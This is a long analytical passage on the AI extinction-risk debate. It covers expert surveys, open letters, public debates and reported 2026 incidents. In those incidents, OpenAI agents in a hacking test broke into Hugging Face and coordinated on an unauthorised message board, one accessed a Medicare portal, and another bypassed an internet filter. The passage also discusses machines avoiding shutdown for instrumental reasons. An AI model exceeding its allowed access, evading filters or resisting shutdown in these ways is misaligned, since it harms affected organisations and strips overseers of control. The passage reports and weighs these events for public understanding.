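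Shapira discussed the article that week with Steven Balik, an investor who had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". When challenged about the label, Balik said he would keep using it if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes, though he also thought Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air". Since Balik seemed to consider him largely harmless, the label was probably retaliation.

Wright argued that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither advocated nor intended, but that it is still reasonable to ask whether certain ways of speaking make violence more likely. Mowshowitz applied this to his own side, asking people who fear extinction to stop calling AI developers "murderers" and saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He also quoted Gary Marcus, who said that an investor had called for violence against Marcus, so the threats were not coming only from people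 who fear AI.

### Two readings of the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

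In September the Australian government announced another case. An OpenAI agent had gained access on June 18 to a data portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach 12 weeks later in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government said it had no evidence of access to anyone's health records.

People who expect machines to escape human control saw these incidents as early examples of it. Zack Korman read the Medicare breach the opposite way. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), he calls the danger mundane and says of the doomers that "they are the risk". He argues that they define superintelligence as something that can defeat any security measure. By that definition, security cannot stop it, and the only hope is alignment, which means building machines without harmful goals. Korman thinks this belief leads AI companies to neglect ordinary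 precautions.

| | Loss of control | Ordinary security failure |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Agents took harmful steps that nobody had asked for | A company let powerful software reach systems that it should not have reached |
| What would help | Systems that do not attempt such things, or a halt to building more capable ones | Better isolation and monitoring, and faster reporting |
| What would count against this reading | The break-ins stop once companies improve security, even as models become more capable | Agents keep finding new ways out after competent repairs |

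Korman is right that defining an unstoppable machine cannot show that one will ever exist. A 12-week delay in reporting a breach is also a human failure, and explaining it requires no theory of machine intelligence. But he describes his opponents less accurately. Many of them want to stop building more capable systems altogether, and they can still support better security in the meantime.

The security reading explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. Ordinary software behind a badly configured firewall does not organise hundreds of copies of itself to investigate a scoring program. However, OpenAI had set these agents a hacking test, so it had asked them to hack, though not to hack that target.

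Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "loss of control". In the weak sense, a system does something its operators neither authorised nor stopped in time, as happened at Hugging Face. The strong sense is that people cannot regain control, which did not happen there because OpenAI contained the agents. Believers exaggerate if they treat the weak kind as proof of the strong kind, while skeptics who say that nothing new happened ignore how the agents behaved.

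A later incident gives a little support to the first reading. OpenAI had strengthened its controls over the summer, but on September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Korman's side can answer that a faulty filter is a familiar problem, and that one more incident after a few weeks of repairs does not show that good security would fail.

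## Expert surveys, open letters and the record of predictions

Most people cannot check a growth model or a safety test, so they ask what the experts think. Both sides have claimed the experts' support. In 2016 they argued over two surveys with very similar results. Skeptics took the results to mean that experts saw no threat, while their opponents concluded that many experts were worried.

### A survey of four groups

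AI researchers had been divided for decades. In a poll from the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

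In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom recall both polls and report their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) rather than using contested terms such as "singularity", and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also estimated how likely it was to be good or bad for humanity in the long run. Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses to about 550 invitations, a rate of 31%.

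| Group | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Existential catastrophe, given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
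| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

About two-thirds of the answers came from attendees of conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped organise or host. The AGI conferences attract researchers who already consider general AI a realistic goal, and this group gave the earliest date and the highest chance of catastrophe. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most cited authors counted as leading experts. Enthusiasm for AI does not explain the whole pattern, because the philosophers' conference drew many critics of bold claims about AI, and attendees who responded still put the chance of catastrophe at 18%.

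### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that press coverage of long-term risk relied on Bostrom's book, which in turn relied on surveys like this one. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows an anonymous survey on his behalf. Fellows are researchers with a long record of important work. Those who answered included Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

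AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

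Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covers 92.5% of the answers. *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked respondents about a date, not about a threat. A person can expect a danger late in the century and still think it serious. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years".

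Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed. The most cited authors in the earlier one had given an even chance of HLMI by 2050, and an even chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Anyone who held those views in 2016 would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. They suggested that his headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been too strong, because the question had no option for people who thought superintelligence was likely but uncertain, and anyone who did not want to say "never" had to pick a date.

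Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most cited authors saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from AI. But on average, the 29 respondents in this group gave a 60% chance to good outcomes and an 8% chance to existential catastrophe. A newspaper could truthfully have reported either that leading researchers expected AI to turn out well or that they saw about a one in twelve chance of disaster.

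Etzioni replied that he had offered data where others had offered assertions, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His survey was good evidence against the claim that superintelligence was close, but Bostrom had not made that claim and even suspected that the surveys' median dates were too early. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made the same point for two researchers concerned about the risk, who expected HLMI later than AI scientists did and wanted to start early because the safety work might take decades. A skeptic could still reply that a distant date weakens the case for starting now, since people who do not know what the machine will look like may solve the wrong problem.

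### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has used a better sampling method, surveying researchers who have published at leading machine-learning venues, whatever their views on the future. It also uses a much stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

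| Survey | Invited authors from | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 used | 2042 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, gave 2060 as the estimate for human-level AI, so the estimate hardly changed until language models became famous. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, which does not fit the field's old joke, noted by Müller and Bostrom, that human-level AI is always about 25 years away.

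AI Impacts did not publish the latest results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

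These answers were 21 months old when they appeared. They also probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

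This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers produced the result by volunteering in large numbers. It also means many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, and thinks they are useful mainly for refuting the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Surveys with other samples and questions have produced very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same extinction question before the talk, gave a median answer of about 50%. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since a person can fear a 10% chance of disaster and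 still worry more, day to day, about misinformation.

The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* put this result next to Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction, which is a far larger harm.

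### Why the dates run from 2042 to 2098

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the public. In its survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both later than 2042, the year AI Impacts' respondents gave.

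| | AI Impacts' HLMI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Cheaper than people | At most five times the cost of people |
| What has to happen | Machines are able to do it | A commercial system does it, and most panelists agree that it does |
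| Median date | 2042 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

HLMI should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI because it includes physical work, yet its forecast date is earlier. Part of the gap exists because the panel's AGI also requires a commercial product and the agreement of most panelists, which both take time after the technology works. The two groups of respondents also differ.

The 2050 figure also assumes that the event happens at all. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Taken as one person's view, this makes the chance of agreement by 2050 only

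0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the overall chance would reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

AI Impacts has found an even larger effect of wording within its own sample. It asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2024 the answers were 2042 and 2098. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had called the two questions logically similar and found an even wider gap between the answers. If machines can do every task, they can also do every job, so at least one of the dates must misstate what the respondents believe. People may picture a demonstration when they read about tasks, and nurses and judges losing their jobs when they read about occupations. A journalist who reports only one of the dates leaves out most of the uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*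 proposes pooling the two sets of answers and always publishing the range.

The institute has itself mixed up two kinds of question. For its first report, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say that a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 had come closest to the truth. The report was widely summarised, for instance by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), as giving that scenario a 23% chance. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a reader noticed the error and the institute corrected the report.

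Meanwhile, small polls have become more common. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. About 22% said AGI already existed, while 52% said it would need a fundamental breakthrough. According to the headline, almost 40% want to slow the development of advanced systems. A month later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both figures could describe the same answers, since the larger one also counts those who want to stop development.

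### What the open letters asked for

Researchers survey a sample of people about their views, whereas only people who agree with an open letter sign it. A long list of signatures therefore shows that many people hold a view, but not what share of a profession holds it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called only for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did LeCun, who did not share their fears. Critics mostly attacked what its most famous signatories had said elsewhere about extinction.

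In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the companies would not. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it along with Musk and Russell. Gebru and Bender complained that the letter distracted from present harms, and skeptics also objected that six months would achieve little. No leading company paused. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that more than 30,000 "experts" signed, but anyone could sign, and many signatories had no background in AI.

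In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it. They could agree because it proposed no measures, and they later disagreed sharply about regulation. LeCun replied that it was too early to discuss the safety of human-level AI when nobody had a design for even dog-level AI.

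In October 2025, another statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could sign this too, since they would expect to lose nothing by banning it. The more serious objection comes from people who cannot see where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins, because a regulator would have to draw that line years before anyone agreed that it mattered.

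### Coxon's resignation and the "sceptics box"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI for three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely believed their work might kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also wrote that executives toned down their views in the press but expressed fear in private.

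Other researchers backed him, though their estimates are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

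The press sometimes merged these statements. According to a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Anthropic researchers put the risk above 10% "this decade". Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade without giving a percentage, and Hubinger's 10% was for the next ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the four years to 2030.

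Prospect magazine found it strange that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political scramble over claims that Bostrom and others had made for years. Emily Bender told the magazine that she lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argued that journalists treat people from the industry as authorities whether they promise wonders or disasters, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned in the same article that regulation built around a "future fantasy" would miss where power lies now.

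Coxon was well placed to know how fast unreleased models were improving and what his colleagues said in private. Outsiders could not easily have learned either, so his testimony on them is useful. Whether a machine would kill everyone also depends on what goals it would have, how well defences would work and how governments would respond, and working on pretraining for years teaches a person little about those. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

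Fisher and Severini argue for a broader definition of expertise because the two sides disagree mainly about history and technological change, which computer scientists do not study. They note that Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

Bender's complaint is therefore a good reason not to defer to insiders on the whole question. It does not show that they are wrong, and linguists and historians have no record of predicting AI either. The worry also extends beyond companies with something to sell. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, many of them at universities, gave a median risk of 10%.

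### Predictions that have come due

Past predictions offer one way to check the experts. Forecasts of runaway technology are older than computers. Fisher and Severini note that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. On the other side, Dafoe and Russell point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

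Skeptics of language models have often predicted that progress would soon stall. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Among proponents, Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

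| Made in | Who | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Adams | Progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | Wrong |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before the end of the century | Wrong |
| 1993 | Vinge | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; arrival between 2005 and 2030 | Not by 2023 on most readings; the window is still open |
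| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045 | Open |
| 2005 | Modis | Internet use in the United States levels off at about 72% | Wrong: 97% of adults in 2026 |
| 2011 | Allen and Greaves | People will still be asking in 2100 whether the singularity is near | Open |
| 2012 | Modis | Transistor counts grow less than eightfold | Wrong by 2022 |
| 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about progress on most tests; models still invent answers |
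| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040: a quarter of experts gave at most 30%, another quarter at least 81% | AI reportedly solved one in 2026 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | By the end of the year, the best model completes 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, before the survey closed |
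| 2026 | Clark | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that can build its own successor | Open |

Proponents who predicted early dates for superintelligence have been wrong, and so have skeptics who predicted a limit to a particular technology or expected progress to stop. Marcus deserves some credit for describing reliability problems that persisted after AI systems passed the supposed wall. Floridi won his bet on the Loebner Prize, but he was wrong about later programs when he applied the same reasoning to them. The table includes only selected, well-known cases, so counting each side's wins would prove little.

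The panels' errors are more informative because they come from many people answering precise questions. METR's measurement nearly reached the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, from the institute's spring 2026 survey, within the first three weeks. Forecasters in the same institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had also underestimated progress on AI tests. These errors are all in the same direction, but many share one cause, an underestimate of how fast language models would improve, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

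### From short-range records to long-range claims

Forecasters learn from the feedback they get on questions that resolve within months. A good record on such questions is evidence that a forecaster weighs news sensibly and is not overconfident. It is weaker evidence that the same person's forecasts for 2050 will be accurate, because nobody has a record of forecasting events like AGI, and a small error in an assumed rate leads to larger forecast errors over longer periods.

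Suppose one forecaster expects the length of the tasks AI can do to double every seven months, and another expects it to double every four. After six months, the second expects tasks about 1.6 times as long as the first does. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference, so both forecasters could have excellent short-range records. After five years, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 86.

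An error in forecasting benchmark scores is also only partial evidence of an error in the date for AGI. If the experts reached 2050 by assuming slow progress on tests, faster progress should make their date earlier. But the panel's definition of AGI also requires a system to beat strong professionals in every office occupation at a limited cost. A forecaster who expects companies, regulators and unusual tasks to cause most of the delay can accept the new test scores and keep the old date.

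A single dated long-range prediction can still provide evidence for one forecaster over another. Clark gave his prediction a 60% chance. If a skeptic gives it 5%, the system's arrival on time would favour Clark by 12 to 1, and its failure to arrive on time would favour the skeptic by about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 to 0.40). One missed date should therefore make people trust Clark's forecasts less, but it would not show that the skeptic was right about everything after 2028.

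## Public debates: the Munk Debate and Pinker against Alexander

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, four researchers argued before an audience about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued about the same subject since 2018 in a book, on blogs and in open letters, but in 2026 he refused to debate it on stage.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes on a motion before and after two teams debate it. On June 22, 2023, the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall.

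The most detailed written account comes from a partisan. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, admitted to a heavy bias and had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He summarised the positions roughly as follows:

| | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes; Bengio thought in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important parts are still missing | No |
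| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, because engineers will make it docile | No, because AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious people cause a catastrophe with AI? | Yes | No, because the defenders will have better AI | No, AI will not make existing threats much worse |
| What comes of taking the risk seriously? | People can prevent the worst | Too much caution stifles innovation | Real, short-term harms get less attention |

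Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, so their estimates differed by a factor of at least ten million. The motion specified neither a probability nor a date, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way.

Von Wendt first said that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Readers of Etzioni's survey had made a similar mistake when they took a date for superintelligence as an opinion about its danger.

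LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun thought superintelligence would come and engineers would keep it safe, while Mitchell did not expect it to come. A vote against the motion did not distinguish between these views. Von Wendt suspected that the disagreement helped their team by making LeCun look moderate beside Mitchell, but called this idea highly speculative.

Listeners on both sides pointed out gaps in the case for the motion. In the podcast discussion *Munk Debate on AI Commentary David Foster*, from MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark never credibly explained how AI would cause extinction. Mitchell had said that a superintelligent machine would obviously not misinterpret people's goals. A reader who agreed with Tegmark regretted that nobody replied that the machine might understand those goals perfectly and still not act on them.

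### What the vote can show

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. They first reported 61% for and 39% against, and later 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

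Von Wendt did not know how many people had replied to the email. If a random sample of 500 audience members had replied, the margin of error would be about four points either way, which is more than the whole swing. The people who replied were probably not a random sample, so the result is even less certain.

Scoring by the swing also favours the side that starts with fewer votes, since it has more people to win over. Suppose that the arguments had no effect and each listener simply switched sides with probability p. The opponents' share would rise by

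0.67p − 0.33p = 0.34p

If 9% of listeners switched at random, the opponents would gain about three points and win.

Munk Debates (2023) introduced a news report on the event by claiming that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote measured only the net change, so more than 3% may have changed their opinions. If 15% had moved one way and 12% the other, the net change would still have been three points.

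A survey can avoid this problem by matching each person's answers from before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did this at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk and a Harvard physicist put counterarguments to him in conversation. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

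The Harvard results show that the event persuaded newcomers, but not that its arguments were sound. Soares was the only invited advocate and co-wrote the study, and the matched results leave out about half of the roughly 180 attendees. The Munk vote shows even less, only that most voters thought AI was an existential threat both before and after the debate.

### Pinker and his critics, 2018 to 2023

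In a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress, Pinker argued that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation, since being good at achieving goals does not give a machine any goals. He also thought the disaster stories contradicted themselves. They assumed engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assumed a machine clever enough to defeat everyone but too stupid to understand what people meant by an instruction.

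Émile Torres, who later co-wrote the attack on the TESCREAL movements, replied that Pinker had ignored the strongest arguments and quoted people out of context. Some admirers of the book thought Pinker had misrepresented Stuart Russell, who also debated him on a podcast. According to a reader's comment in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Russell challenged Pinker to publish his reasons for not being alarmed in a journal, where other researchers could look for flaws in them.

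In June 2022, Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus were arguing about whether larger language models would stop making GPT-3's silly mistakes. Pinker and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, joined them in an email discussion. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's answer.

Pinker separated whether people use language as GPT-3 does from whether larger models would lead to humanlike AI. On the first question, he pointed out that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, by his estimate about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Asked whether each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, he wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He added that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how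 well it could imitate them. Later models overcame many of those blunders, and people now use them for both jobs. The comparison with children still stands because it concerns how people learn and does not limit what a machine can do.

Pinker's tone was harsher in March 2023, in an email exchange that the political writer Richard Hanania published. Pinker wrote that talk of an existential threat from AI had lost touch with biology, psychology and the history of technology. He said people started from a few assumptions and added one doubtful step after another until they were far beyond anything plausible. Michael Shermer's argument about long chains of events is similar, and the same reply applies, that there may be several routes to disaster. The blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted the passage with near agreement. Pinker also blamed the mistake on belonging to a "community"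 that prides itself on brainpower, but this is a claim about the people and doesn't show that they are wrong.

### The letters of 2026

On September 20, 2026, Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate "anywhere, anytime", with an audience vote and money at stake. Podcasters and debating societies offered to host it.

Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, favour clever put-downs and displays of dominance, and depend on who is in the audience. He thought any bet should be on verifiable predictions. His only debate of this kind had been a Munk Debate about human progress, which his team won after Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker apologised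 for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but called most doom scenarios "preposterous". He then set out his arguments and invited a written reply.

Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding it had not been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Alexander had accused Pinker of promoting the ideas that people fear AI because they are male and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied making personal attacks and insisted that criticising an idea is different from criticising a person, a fair distinction that he had not kept to in 2023.

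On November 23 Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It began with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had co-written in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and seems safe, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker joked that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was only about six weeks away. The joke is unfair as a test of the forecast, since the passage he quoted puts the killing in 2030. He also cited Alexander's own estimates that AI has a one in five to one in three chance of wiping out humanity, a much stronger claim than saying that disaster is possible.

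### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker's central argument is that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others. In 2022 he defined it as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. By this definition, a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expected "just better and better gadgets".

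Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but thought an example would be enough. He imagined a computer simulation of Einstein's brain that ran a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. At that speed, ten years of thought would take less than four days. If such machines copied themselves and other great minds, Aaronson argued, they would soon dominate intellectual life, whatever anyone called them.

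Pinker objected that a thousandfold speedup is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, since a search needs good judgement about where to look. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's judgement, which answers the objection. Like Kelly, Pinker also objected that science has to wait for experiments. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915 mainly by thinking, but astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to measure whether the sun bent starlight as he had predicted.

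In July, replying to a reader who asked why he defended IQ but not machine intelligence, Pinker compared the general factor in IQ scores to an athlete's total in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but the total does not explain how bodies work or how to build a super-athlete. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could recognise but nobody will ever see. Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, pointed out that this was a new position. In June Pinker had called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, but now he was saying that superintelligence was physically unrealistic, a claim that needs evidence about the world. As some evidence against it, Aaronson noted that the width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy had restricted the size of human brains, and that evolution had not shaped them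 for advanced mathematics. He asked whether Pinker was predicting that machines would take thousands of years to surpass people at everything important, or saying that it would not matter if they did.

Alexander's reply in 2026 avoided definitions. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be better still. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. He quoted Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 as failed predictions. The criticism is mostly fair, though in 2023 Pinker had doubted only that AI would improve exponentially, and steady improvement does not contradict that. The trend also cannot settle Pinker's point about experiments, because it does not show how much a very good model could discover without experiments.

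### The wish to dominate

In 2022 Pinker warned against imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". LeCun similarly said in Toronto that intelligence and dominance do not go together. Both are right that a machine need not have the drive to dominate found in social apes.

The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Even a program with no wish for power is more likely to finish a job by Friday if nobody turns it off on Thursday. Russell had explained this idea to Pinker on the podcast, but Pinker did not address it in his reply to Aaronson, and several readers complained that he had missed the argument.

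Instrumental convergence shows that machines can behave dangerously without a lust for power, but not how often trained machines will do so. A reader of von Wendt's post made a related criticism of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The reader argued that even if the thesis is true, developers might find it fairly easy to give machines acceptable goals. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is some evidence that agents take harmful steps for instrumental reasons, but it happened during a hacking test, so it is weak evidence of how machines behave when doing ordinary work.

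### The single-goal machine

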